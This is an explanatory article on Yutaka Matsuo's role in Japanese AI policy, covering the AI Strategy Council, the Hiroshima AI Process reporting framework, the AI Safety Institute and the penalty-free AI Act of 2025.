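# Yutaka Matsuo on Japan's AI strategy, regulation and safety policy

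## Yutaka Matsuo's posts and the agenda he set out in 2023

Yutaka Matsuo (born 1975) is a Japanese computer scientist and a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo. Since May 2023 he has chaired the Japanese government's main expert bodies on artificial intelligence. His laboratory works on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and on generative AI, which produces text and images. He pushes his students to start companies, several of which have gone public.

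According to his University of Tokyo profile, Yutaka Matsuo graduated from the university in 1997 and received his doctorate in 2002. He then worked at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute, and was a visiting researcher at Stanford. He returned to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor in 2007 and became a full professor in 2019. Since 2017 he has also headed the Japan Deep Learning Association, which promotes the technology in industry.

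### The government bodies he has chaired

Before 2023, Matsuo had already served on a government council on competition in digital markets and, from 2021, on the council for a "new capitalism", according to the career summary that opens his slide deck *生成AIの動向と日本の展望* ("Trends in generative AI and Japan's prospects") (Matsuo, 2024). He first became a chair with the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), a group of eight experts that first met at the prime minister's office on 11 May 2023. In the summer of 2024, the council created the AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会) to consider whether and how Japan should legislate. Matsuo chaired that group too, with Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, as his deputy.

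Japan's AI Act of 2025, a law promoting the technology, put a headquarters of ministers in charge of AI policy. Parliament passed it on 28 May. Five days later, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told the council's fourteenth meeting that the government would set up the headquarters and a new expert body by autumn, and he asked the members to continue their work there, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The new sixteen-member expert panel (人工知能戦略専門調査会) consisted of all eight people who had sat on the council at its first meeting, five from the study group and three newcomers. The members elected Matsuo chair at the panel's first meeting, on 19 September 2025, and he still held the post on 26 June 2026, according to the minutes of the sixth meeting, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回） 議事概要* (2026).

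No decision formally dissolving the old council has turned up. The committee of ministers above it still exists, and the government amended that committee's founding rules on 1 September 2025 to include the new AI headquarters. The university's profile, which still lists Matsuo as chair of the "AI Strategy Conference", may therefore be technically correct, but in practice it is out of date. The AI Strategic Headquarters' *人工知能戦略専門調査会の設置について（案）* (2025), the draft decision that set up the new panel, gives that panel the work on the national plan, the guidelines and the investigations under the AI Act.

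A chair of this sort mostly decides procedure. The council's rules came from the ministers' committee's *「イノベーション政策強化推進のための有識者会議」の設置について* (2018), which covers a group of related expert councils. The chief cabinet secretary, as head of the ministers' committee, picked the topics, the members and the chair. Meetings were closed unless the chair opened them, and he could withhold parts of the record. On the new panel, the prime minister appoints the members, the members elect the chair, and the chair decides anything about how the panel runs that the founding decision leaves open.

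Ministers decide policy. The headquarters, which the prime minister leads and every minister belongs to, first met on 12 September 2025, for twenty minutes. Ishiba told the ministers to begin drafting the AI Basic Plan, the national strategy under the new law, around four headings: using AI, creating it, making it more trustworthy and working alongside it (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略本部（第１回） 議事概要*, 2025). Matsuo's panel first met a week later and commented on a draft outline. A chair can influence what goes under such headings, but only if ministers want the advice. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had said in 2023 that he wanted the council's work to feed into government strategy and international rules.

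### Commercial ties

Matsuo also sits on company boards. SoftBank Group's *Biography* (2024) lists him as an outside director of the technology investor since June 2019 and a member of its committee for nominations and pay. It classes him as independent, which refers to his distance from SoftBank's management and not to whether SoftBank has a stake in the policies he advises on.

SoftBank has a stake in AI policy because it has invested heavily in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and in AI infrastructure through the Stargate Project. In late July 2025, eight weeks after chairing the council's meeting on Japan's AI Act, Matsuo signed a message to SoftBank's shareholders, *Driving Toward ASI with a Bold Balance of Offense and Defense* (Matsuo, 2025). He defended the OpenAI investment against doubts about its price, called the logic of the Act sound, and wrote that SoftBank's attempt to take on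 the American giants "deserves far more support from across Japan". He described his job on the board as scrutinising the founder Masayoshi Son's ambitions from the shareholders' point of view, which is a director's proper duty but a different one from advising the public.

He has been a technical adviser to the company Matsuo Institute since 2020 and an outside director of Panasonic Holdings since 2025. The university's profile lists the SoftBank, Panasonic and Matsuo Institute posts as current, and it is recent enough to include appointments from 2026. But it also lists him as chair of the old council, so it is decent but not conclusive evidence that he still holds these posts. A search found no published criticism of these ties and no statement from Matsuo on how he keeps the roles apart. Others on the original council had such interests too, including the president of Sakura Internet,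 a cloud computing company, and the head of a Sony research firm.

### The agenda of May 2023

At its first meeting, the council discussed, among other issues, what kind of rules Japan should want. Soft law means guidelines and codes that state what companies ought to do but carry no legal penalty, such as the AI guidelines for businesses that two Japanese ministries finalised in April 2024 after bringing a draft to Matsuo's council. Hard law means duties that the state can enforce with orders and penalties, such as those in the European Union's AI Act. One member thought that framing the debate as a choice between the two was becoming unproductive, since reasonable hard law can help businesses by making the rules predictable. Another wanted soft law wherever possible. The minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), do not name the speakers, so neither opinion can be attributed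 to Matsuo.

Matsuo set out his own views in *３つの論点に対する意見* ("Opinions on three issues"), a two-slide document from the second meeting. Both slides carry Matsuo Institute's copyright line.

He began with risk, arguing that Japan should settle its approach at home and then make it known abroad, starting from its existing "human-centric" AI principles. It should not tolerate misuse or crime, and it should respond to threats to the systems society depends on. He also said the government needed to find out where existing law was adequate and set up a way to respond quickly to unknown risks. The list is lawyerly and practical, and it doesn't mention people losing control of a powerful system, unless "unknown risks" includes that.

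He was more specific about development. He argued that Japan needed to build its own generative AI and should fund computing power and data as infrastructure. He wanted state bodies to provide data, and he called for a large expansion of private data centres and of ABCI, the AI supercomputer at AIST, with a share of the capacity for universities. His most pointed proposal departed from the habit of giving everyone a small share of public resources. He proposed gradually concentrating them on the companies and organisations that had proved they could build models.

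Most of the rest of the agenda was already under discussion. In a written statement for the first meeting, the economy minister Yasutoshi Nishimura had promised to expand ABCI and to support private firms with money from the previous year's supplementary budget. Matsuo recommended that support before it appeared, but the idea can't have originated with him.

The last part of the agenda was about using AI, which Matsuo justified by Japan's shortage of workers. He wanted support for language models built for particular fields, such as medicine, finance, law, public administration and manufacturing. He also wanted small firms to get help and examples to copy, with the government going first as an exemplary user. Regional universities and technical colleges would train people, and accelerator programmes would help them found companies.

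His other slide was a forecast, which has held up well. He expected language models to learn to operate browsers and other software, and to take on office tasks that last hours, then days, then weeks. By November 2025 the Cabinet Office was describing AI agents that carry out work on their own as a recent advance. He also expected public training data to run short, which would make privately held data more valuable. He did not predict whether specialised models for fields like medicine would remain competitive or a single giant model would dominate. He wrote that experts disagreed and that the answer mattered for competition.

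### How to compete from behind

The slides list the measures but give little of the reasoning, which Matsuo discussed at a roundtable held by the Japan Economic Foundation on 4 April 2024. When the moderator opened with the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, Matsuo said this was not necessarily a good place to start. He preferred to talk about the many areas where existing technology could already raise productivity. To address risks, he wanted research into the data used to train models and into guardrails against dangerous or discriminatory output.

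On competition, Matsuo conceded that Japan is "completely behind the rest of the world in the digital field", with people there holding meetings on Zoom and writing in Word. Because AI is another digital technology, Japan starts out facing foreign firms that are already strong. Those who are ahead can use their current advantage to build the next one. For a country without that advantage, what Matsuo called the strategy of the loser is to keep making the best available moves and wait for an opening. He gave a change of administration in the United States as an example.

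He also had a theory about what stops Japan from acting. Inside companies, the person in charge of a project doesn't want to be responsible for it. Somebody asks whether a language model trained on personal information is itself personal information, the lawyers can only answer that it might be, and the company drops the project. He wanted the government to set precedents that people could cite, so that no individual had to carry the risk. This explains why a promoter of AI put gaps in existing law so near the top of his agenda, since he thought legal uncertainty was holding Japan back.

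The waiting strategy is hard to prove wrong, because if Japan stays behind, one can always say the opening hasn't come yet. But if leaders turn each advantage into the next, waiting puts Japan at a greater disadvantage every year, and the opening has to be bigger to be of any use. It therefore matters whether Japan has at least kept within reach, and at the roundtable Matsuo thought it had. He said the gap had not narrowed, but Japan was "not far behind".

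The best comparison comes from the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a set of slides from November 2025 on the panel's work.

| | Individuals who have used generative AI, 2023 → 2024 | Companies using it at work, 2023 → 2024 | Private investment in AI, 2023 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% → 26.7% | 46.8% → 55.2% | $0.7bn → $0.9bn |
| Germany | 34.6% → 59.2% | 72.7% → 90.3% | not given |
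| United States | 46.3% → 68.8% | 84.7% → 90.6% | $67.2bn → $109.1bn |
| China | 56.3% → 81.2% | 84.4% → 95.8% | $7.8bn → $9.3bn |

The share of Japanese individuals who had tried generative AI nearly tripled in a year, but the gap with Germany still widened from 25 percentage points to about 32. Among companies, the gap with Germany grew from 26 points to 35, though Japanese companies gained a little on American ones, which had less room to grow. In private investment, Japan slipped from twelfth place to fourteenth. The United Arab Emirates, one place below Japan in 2023, more than quadrupled its investment and rose to eighth, so a country starting from behind could evidently move fast. The Cabinet Office concluded that AI use in Japan had not advanced far enough and that investment was stagnating, a much gloomier assessment than Matsuo's in 2024.

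These numbers stop at 2024, and the government has since published mostly projections, which can't show whether the strategy is working. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a lecture given in July, cites a forecast that AI-related investment, for example in data centres, would triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029.

Japanese model development is harder to judge. The public support that Matsuo asked for has arrived. Since February 2024 the economy ministry has run a programme called GENIAC, which helps developers obtain computing power and puts them in touch with organisations that hold data. The ministry's Tsuruoka (2025), in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, described the programme and also reported a digital trade deficit of 6.7 trillion yen in 2024, warning that full dependence on foreign AI would increase it. But the deficit also includes things like video streaming and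 online advertising, so it is weak evidence about the quality of Japanese models. These figures don't show whether the support has produced models that people would choose over American or Chinese ones.

Matsuo has become more optimistic. In June 2025 he told the council that Japan had more room to grow because it had used so little AI. At the panel's first meeting that September, he said that with the right strategy Japan could compete with the world, and that this was the moment for a counter-attack. Ishiba had used the same phrase the week before, and the AI minister, Minoru Kiuchi, had used it at the start of the meeting.

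In the Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回）議事概要* (2025), Matsuo doesn't say what the opening is, but other members made suggestions. Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, argued that building a capable model no longer cost hundreds of billions of yen. Masaya Mori, of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, pointed to the engineering data and craft knowledge inside Japanese manufacturers, which he thought the American technology giants had not yet organised. That fits Matsuo's expectation in 2023 that private data would become more valuable, and it is probably the best case for an opening. But Kunihiro Tanaka, the president of Sakura Internet, observed that Japan had once been strong in robotics and now trailed the United States and China there too.

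In 2023 Matsuo left open whether specialised systems can compete with one giant model. The government has backed specialised systems anyway. The July 2026 lecture emphasised "vertical AI", meaning systems for particular industries, and "physical AI", which runs robots and other machines.

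## The Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Safety Institute

In May 2023, Matsuo argued that Japan should settle its approach to AI risk at home and then make it known abroad, but the international work came first. Japan held the G7 presidency that year, and at the Hiroshima summit in May the G7 leaders told their ministers to work out common rules for generative AI. This effort became the Hiroshima AI Process.

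The ministers agreed on an outline by 7 September. On 30 October, the G7 leaders welcomed eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, along with a code of conduct based on them. They also asked for a complete framework by the end of the year (G7 leaders' statement, 2023). In December, the G7 extended the principles to everyone who designs, supplies or uses advanced AI systems. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), it also added a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and sharing information about risks such as disinformation.

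### The code and the company reports

The code is a voluntary guide for organisations building the most advanced systems. According to the summary in Matsuo's 2024 slides, developers should identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before they release it. They should publish what the system can and can't do, and which uses it is unsuited to. They should also develop watermarks or similar techniques so people can recognise AI-generated content. The summary doesn't specify how much testing is enough, or how bad the results have to be before a developer should withhold a system.

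In September 2023, a member of Matsuo's council asked who would monitor whether companies followed such a code. The Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) records the remark without naming the member. The member pointed out that the Council of Europe, which was drafting an AI treaty, was discussing whether each country would need an independent supervisor.

The G7 chose something much lighter, a questionnaire that companies fill in. It agreed in 2024 to develop a way of monitoring the code, and had the questionnaire by December. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run the reporting framework since February 2025 and publishes the companies' answers in full. The first nineteen reports came out that April, according to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

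The questions cover seven themes, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and the labelling of AI content. A second version, launched in May 2026, combines tick-boxes with written descriptions. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo explain in the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) that readers can now count the organisations that report a practice and see how they carry it out.

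In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Russo and Choi write that 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, meaning the model together with the tools, data and other software it can reach. All of this information comes from the organisations' own accounts.

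By 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list showed 35 reports for the year, up from 25 in 2025. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, but no Chinese developer is on the list. The total is a poor measure of how many developers of advanced AI take part, because it also counts organisations such as a preparatory school in Korea, which reported in both years, and the Paris transport operator RATP, which joined in 2026.

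More than fifty organisations had pledged to report when the new version came out, according to the OECD (2026). Fewer than half had done so by the end of November. Amazon, the French developer Mistral and SoftBank were among those that had not, though Amazon and SoftBank did report in 2025. Reports submitted by 15 January 2027 will still count towards the OECD's next analysis.

The OECD states that it does not review or verify the reports before publication, and that taking part does not certify that an organisation complies with the code.

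### What Matsuo's council contributed

Seven governments negotiated the principles and the code of the Hiroshima AI Process. In November 2023 the science minister, Sanae Takaichi, credited the ministries involved, especially those for internal affairs and foreign affairs, with bringing the texts together under Japan's chairmanship (Cabinet Office, *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023). Some sources wrongly credit Matsuo's council with the whole process. In the Japan Economic Foundation's English text of the April 2024 roundtable, the moderator introduces him as chairman of the council "which compiled the Hiroshima AI Process".

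In its provisional summary of issues in May 2023, the council called on Japan to take a leading role in making international rules. In June, the members discussed how Japan should respond in the Hiroshima AI Process, with a G7 questionnaire and draft answers in front of them (Cabinet Office, *第3回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023). In August, they discussed the next steps and saw a paper on what the interim results might look like (Cabinet Office, *第4回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023).

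The best evidence of influence comes from Hideki Murai, the prime minister's adviser who led the officials working on AI. He told the council in September that the G7 had agreed on the outline of the developers' principles on the basis of a Japanese proposal, which the council had discussed at its previous meeting. His remark connects a particular discussion to a particular text. Kishida went further in December and thanked the council's members for giving the process its "compass", according to the minutes of the seventh meeting. His remark is weaker evidence because prime ministers often praise their advisers at the end of the year.

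How much the members changed in that proposal is unknown. The government did not publish the draft answers or the August paper, so outsiders can't trace a sentence of the code to the council, let alone to Matsuo. Officials were also preparing Japan's position separately. Their AI Strategy Team discussed it on 12 July, according to the Cabinet Office's *第 9 回 AI 戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023). (The Matsuo on that meeting's attendance list is a Cabinet Office official, not the professor.)

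In November 2023, an unnamed council member complained that the developers' principles did not mention disinformation. The twelfth principle, which came a month later, did mention it. The topic would probably have come up without the complaint, though, because the same member acknowledged that the G7 was planning to deal with disinformation separately.

### Between the European Union and the United States

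Matsuo was pleased with Japan's position. Asked at the roundtable to compare Japan with the European Union, he said the EU had taken a strong regulatory position and the United States was focusing on innovation, while Japan and the United Kingdom were "striking a balance". In a remark included in the Japanese text of the roundtable but missing from the English one, he said it was unusual for Japan to lead an international debate on a cutting-edge technology, or even to have a presence in it. He added that governments liked to use AI policy for political display, when they ought to be working out what was good for the economy. Asked at the end for a key phrase about the future, he said AI policy was in very good shape and Japan should carry on.

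He therefore judged whether the balance was right mainly by the economy. He didn't explain how to tell whether Japan had enough regulation to be safe.

Matsuo made a similar case on 31 May 2024 at a briefing for foreign journalists from eight countries, including China, Russia and the United States (FPCJ, *Generative AI and Japanese Initiatives*, 2024). In his slides, he presented the Hiroshima AI Process, the AI Safety Institute and the guidelines for businesses as some of the "best moves" Japan had made in a year, and described Japan's response as no slower than other countries'. He also compared Japan with Singapore point by point. He noted that Japan had its guidelines but was still discussing how to make sure companies followed them.

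The same slides make the United States look less hands-off than his April remark did. They include President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered safety standards for AI systems as well as innovation. His comparison became more accurate in 2025, after President Trump repealed that order. But by then the EU and the UK were also moving towards deregulation, according to *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Being halfway between two other positions is a weak argument for a policy, because the midpoint moves whenever they do.

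The obvious objection to the Hiroshima code is that it is voluntary and binds nobody. CSIS is broadly sympathetic to Japan's approach, but concedes that small firms often never hear of such guidelines and malicious actors ignore them. It argues that guidelines do reduce the risks companies create by accident, mainly at large firms. It also suggests that soft law may still work in Japan because most businesses there accept such norms as part of their relationship with government. But the Hiroshima code is for developers of the most advanced AI systems, few of whom are Japanese.

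Defenders reply that the code lets different legal systems work together. Japan can't set standards through market power, as the United States can, or turn its own rules into global standards, as the EU can. It has therefore tried to get countries to agree on core principles that each can fit into its own law. In September 2023, a member of Matsuo's council made the more practical argument that if the Japanese government publishes a list of things to disclose, a foreign company's local office has something to show its head office.

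This has worked well as diplomacy. A wider "Friends Group" had 59 countries and regions by November 2025, according to slides from the internal affairs ministry. The group adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* page.

The benefit is smaller for companies. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026) treats the reporting framework and the EU's rules as complementary, but they diverge in places. The OECD also warns that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework, so a company that reports under the Hiroshima code still has to satisfy EU law separately. Compatible rules mainly reduce costs for companies that already intend to follow them, which does not address the worry about companies that don't.

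### The AI Safety Institute

Kishida announced Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the council's meeting of 21 December 2023. Britain and the United States had just created their own institutes, and he wanted a Japanese partner for them that would study how to evaluate AI safety and draw up standards. Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations founded AISI in February 2024, inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. It supports the government's work on safety and is supposed to be a hub for information within Japan, but it isn't a regulator.

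The institute's factsheet, which covers developments up to 13 March 2026, lists two of its guides, both from 2024. One is about what to look at when evaluating the safety of an AI system. The other is about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The director, Akiko Murakami, was also chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan when she took the job. In April 2024, she said that guidelines the government could keep updating were ideal, since a law can be out of date by the time it takes effect. In December 2025, she still wanted to strengthen guidelines first, but by then she thought the government should consider legal changes at the same time.

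Matsuo is connected to AISI mostly through her. She was his deputy on the group that studied legislation, and she is a member of the expert panel he now chairs. At the 2024 roundtable, Chizuru Suga of the economy ministry also said Matsuo would support the institute, but she didn't say how.

At the expert panel's third meeting, on 5 December 2025, Murakami said that AISI had too few staff and too little money compared with its counterparts abroad, and proposed doubling both. She also wanted the institute to have a clearer mission, and argued against creating new organisations while qualified people were scarce.

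The director had an interest in a bigger budget, but several members agreed with her, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Yosuke Okada, who runs the AI company ABEJA, supported a drastic expansion. Masaya Mori of Hakuhodo DY thought AISI was becoming more important because AI was making cyberattacks more numerous and sophisticated, and the Japanese language no longer protected the country from them. The law professor Naoto Ikegai suggested looking at foreign institutes to decide on AISI's staff and budget.

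The disagreement was over what a bigger AISI should do. Ren Ito of Sakana AI favoured giving it work beyond safety, but warned against handing it everything before the panel had discussed which functions it should have. Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, welcomed an expansion but also wanted a separate think tank inside government to monitor AI and set benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with Murakami's plea for no new organisations. Her argument is better if the shortage of people is as bad as she says, since two bodies would compete for the same few experts. But Kawahara had a point too, because an institute that also tracks how many companies use AI has less time to test whether AI is safe.

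Matsuo's recorded remarks do not mention AISI, but the minutes give only the main opinions, so the omission doesn't show that he opposed the expansion. He praised the draft AI Basic Plan as compact and clear, asked for careful thought about numerical targets, and returned to the theme of a counter-attack. He had some influence over the outcome, since the members left the final handling of the draft plan and the accompanying guidelines to him as chair.

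### Matsuo on AI risk

CSIS distinguishes two worries about AI. The first is that people's use of AI will cause harm, for example to safety or human rights. The second is that AI will develop into artificial general intelligence, with abilities as broad as a human's, and threaten humanity's survival. CSIS argues that the Japanese public worries less about the second than Western publics do, and that this is the main reason Japan prefers soft law.

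The public comments on the panel's drafts in November 2025 are consistent with this. The government received 352 comments on the draft guidelines, mostly about disinformation and intellectual property. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony took them as a sign of strong aversion to risk. The Japanese public is evidently worried about AI, but the worries in these comments were mostly about harms that already exist.

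Matsuo's remarks at the April 2024 roundtable were about the first kind of risk as well. He declined to start from the singularity because, in the Japanese text, he thought it would make the discussion sprawl. He then predicted several more major breakthroughs over the next five, ten or twenty years, and concluded that the important thing was to use AI properly. When the moderator raised grave concerns about jobs, social stability and security, Matsuo agreed that there were various risks to deal with, but his examples were the technical ones of training data and guardrails. When he spoke of controlling models, he meant controlling what they produce, and he did not discuss a model that might resist control. Murakami did mention that fast progress might bring a risk of the singularity in future, though she thought the benefits to companies were greater for now.

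This approach is defensible, because guardrails help against severe misuse as well as rude chatbots, and a government adviser has to start somewhere. But Matsuo expects several more major breakthroughs, which is good reason to ask what the resulting systems might do, and he did not address that question.

Matsuo almost certainly knew of it. Yoshua Bengio visited his laboratory in March 2024, three weeks before the roundtable. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had become one of the best-known people warning about loss of control. Matsuo cited the visit on a slide for the foreign press as a sign of Japan's growing presence in AI.

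These remarks are more than two and a half years old. By 2026, loss of control had become part of the Japanese debate, in proposals to impose legal duties on developers of high-performance AI.

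## The AI Act of 2025 and its lack of penalties

In February 2024, four lawyers and a law professor working with a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) drafted a law that would have imposed duties on developers of powerful AI models and penalized those who ignored them. The AI Act that parliament passed in May 2025 had no penalties.

### From a draft with penalties to a promotion law

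*責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the government designate certain developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other AI products. The government would choose these developers by the scale and purpose of their models, but the proposal left open how to measure scale.

Designated developers would have seven duties, modelled on voluntary commitments that fifteen companies had made in the United States. They would have to test models in especially risky areas, using both their own staff and outsiders, and protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models. They would also share information about risks with the government and publish what their models could and couldn't do. Industry would write the detailed standards, and developers would report regularly to the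 government or to a body such as AISI. If a developer broke its duties, or something went wrong, officials could demand information and inspect its premises. The state could also impose fines and criminal penalties, but the drafters hadn't decided how large these would be.

The drafters worried that the Japanese government would be unable to get information about AI models. A company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process might launch a service in Japan while the government knew nothing about the model's training data or security. If an American or European model caused an accident, its developer might deal first with authorities that, unlike Japan's, could compel answers. Of the five drafters, Atsushi Okada served on Matsuo's council, and Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai served on his study group, which was created that summer.

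Official documents were more cautious. In April, the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) favoured voluntary action backed by soft law and the minimum necessary hard law. In May, the government's AI Strategy Team asked in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について（概要）* (2024) whether laws should supplement soft law for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. According to Hiroki Habuka's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, published by CSIS, both the February draft and the May paper recommended new rules for large foundation models. This is true of the draft, but in the May summary the team only asked whether such rules were necessary.

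The council discussed the May paper on the 22nd, and the members who spoke about it mostly approved. One wanted to use soft law as far as possible while considering legal rules for high-risk AI, and thought much of the disagreement arose because people meant different things by "high risk". Another said companies shouldn't have to do business in a legal grey zone. The Cabinet Office's minutes do not name these speakers and contain no statement by Matsuo on regulation. He gave a presentation on AI in industry, and Hideki Murai, by then deputy chief cabinet secretary, quoted him as saying that Japan had been losing 20 to 80 and was now losing 30 to 70.

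The study group first met on 2 August, jointly with the council. Prime Minister Kishida gave it four principles: combine innovation with measures proportionate to risk, keep the system flexible, fit it to international rules, and make the government buy and use AI properly. Matsuo said Japan had to make AI safer through both technology and institutions to use and develop more of it. He passed on several opinions from council members, including one that legal measures could start small as long as they didn't come too late. He himself thought it was excellent that the debate had started so early, and said Japan had to balance risk against innovation. He did not say whether he wanted penalties, according to the joint minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

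Other members were more specific. One wanted restraint in any new law for now, but suggested that model developers regularly report how they managed risk and notify the government of serious incidents. Another also favoured restraint, but had noticed that foreign companies changed the subject once they heard that Japan's guidelines carried no penalty, and thought Japan might need legal force to get information from them.

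By November 2024, a Cabinet Office paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills, already described a law "promoting" AI, with a national strategy and a headquarters to run it. The public did not see the study group's draft report until 26 December. The public was therefore commenting on a law whose basic form already existed, though the paper doesn't prove that officials bypassed the group, which had been meeting since August.

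According to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024), the draft report recommended limiting legal regulation to problems that companies could not be expected to deal with voluntarily. It also recommended a law allowing the government to ask companies in Japan and abroad for information. Prime Minister Ishiba told officials to submit a bill soon.

The government received 4,557 comments on the draft interim report in four weeks. The secretariat's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) attributes 4,217 to 1,868 individuals and the other 340 to 38 organisations. About three-quarters of the individuals' comments were about matters such as disinformation and regulation. Many organisations asked the government not to overdo investigations and certification schemes. Officials then added labour law and suicide prevention law to the report's list of relevant statutes. They also mentioned, as possible measures against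 disinformation, duties to label AI-generated content and to tell people when they are using an AI service. They told the members that the report's substance had not changed.

Matsuo played a mostly procedural role at the meeting of 4 February 2025, which adopted the report. He asked whether the members approved the report, and nobody objected. He thanked them, praised AISI's first year and asked the government to use the report and the public comments in its policy. The minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), do not show him defending the choice to leave out penalties.

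The cabinet sent the bill to parliament on 28 February. The bill had only 28 articles, according to *AI新法を読み解く* (Fukuoka, 2025), a guide by a lawyer who had sat on the study group. On 24 April, the lower house's cabinet committee adopted a resolution on how the government should apply the law. The committee asked for stronger measures against deepfake pornography and for research on AI alignment, or making AI act in line with human ethics, values and aims. Matsuo testified in the lower house and, by his own later account, made his argument there about Japan's room to grow.

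Parliament passed the Act on 28 May, and it came fully into force on 1 September. At the council's fourteenth meeting, on 2 June, Matsuo said the government should make the most of having no penalties and investigate boldly, but he was summing up what members had said. His own opinion, which the minutes record separately, covered the use of AI in medicine, public administration and robotics, as well as training people and supporting start-ups, but did not mention penalties. In July he told SoftBank's shareholders in a message that the logic of the Act was sound, which is better evidence that he supported it.

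### Why the direction changed

Habuka, writing for CSIS, begins with politics abroad. Donald Trump won the American election in November 2024 and repealed President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, while European leaders were starting to worry that the EU had regulated too much. The repeal came too late to explain the Japanese draft report. People may have been influenced by expecting it, but members of the study group had already called for restraint in August. One argued that if Japan's rules were stricter than America's, companies would lose their reason to develop AI in Japan. Trump's victory made that argument more persuasive, but the argument did not depend on it.

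CSIS also points to the LDP's loss of its majority in October 2024, which made ambitious legislation harder to pass. This is plausible, but the public did not obviously want a weaker law. The government's own summary of the bill cited a KPMG survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, compared with 67% of Americans. Only 13% thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use. Opposition parties had no obvious reason to refuse to consider fines for foreign AI companies.

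The government's main justification was that Japan lagged in developing and using AI. The lag was just as real in February 2024, when the lawyers drafted their penalties, so it can't explain the change by itself. It is also a better argument against burdening the many companies that use AI than against regulating the few that build the largest models. A defender of the Act could reply that regulating those few would also slow adoption if foreign developers kept their products out of Japan to avoid the rules.

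Another view is that existing laws already cover most harms. The study group's report matched risks to the statutes that dealt with them, which CSIS finds reasonable because AI mostly amplifies existing dangers. The report also rejected regulating only large foundation models and recommended basing any future rules on actual risk instead of model size. CSIS adds that nobody yet knows how to assess the safety of advanced models well. That is a good reason not to write a fixed safety standard into law, but it does not justify letting developers refuse to provide information without being fined.

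Politics in Japan and abroad probably strengthened a preference for restraint that many of the people involved already had. The change also looks smaller when measured from the government's question in May 2024 rather than from the lawyers' draft.

### What the Act does

According to the government's summary, the Act lets the prime minister's headquarters ask government bodies for cooperation. The government must adopt an AI Basic Plan covering everything from basic research to everyday use, and draw up guidelines that fit international norms such as the G7 code. The Act also gives responsibilities to local governments, research institutions, businesses and the public. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for those that don't.

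Under Article 16, the government collects information, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and considers countermeasures. It can give companies guidance, advice and information, but the article does not let it fine them or order them to withdraw a model. CSIS reports that, before the bill passed, Ishiba had spoken of legislation that would let the government give guidance first and take stronger measures if that failed. Under the Act, the stronger measures have to come from other laws.

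Those laws still have their own penalties. Someone who uses AI to commit fraud can go to prison for fraud, and a bank or hospital that uses AI still has to follow the rules of its industry. The Act also has a review clause, so the government can propose changes if this arrangement proves inadequate.

### Legal uncertainty and published precedents

Matsuo's most distinctive argument about AI law is that uncertainty stops Japanese companies from acting. He made it at the April 2024 roundtable, before the study group existed, when asked what start-ups needed.

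One of his examples was a Japanese company that trains a model in the cloud on a server in Singapore. Some people around him thought Singapore's copyright law might apply. If it did, every company that used cloud computing would have to find out where its servers were and which country's law governed them. Matsuo thought there was almost no real risk, but hearing about the possibility made things harder for the person in charge of the project.

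His other example was a model that might itself count as personal information because of its training data. A developer can remove names and addresses from that data, but some may remain even after a careful search. If the model counts as personal information, the developer must handle the whole model under the rules for personal information.

Matsuo asked the government to organise the publication of precedents so that individual managers would not have to bear the risk themselves, according to the Japan Economic Foundation's text. Legal experts would state that a company may make a particular decision in a given kind of case, or the government would point to a project that had already gone ahead in Japan.

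This is an argument for clearer rules, and only indirectly for fewer. Both of his examples come from existing copyright and privacy law, so leaving penalties out of the AI Act doesn't solve either problem. The examples also weaken the claim that existing laws are enough, because his managers can't interpret those laws. A strict law can also be clear. If the government had named the few developers with special duties, as the February 2024 draft proposed, every other company would have known those duties did not apply to it.

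A nervous manager who is unsure about the law will worry more if a mistake could lead to a fine, so a vague new law with heavy fines would probably have made Matsuo's problem worse. But that is an objection to fines in a vague law, and the drafters in 2024 could have answered it by defining their terms.

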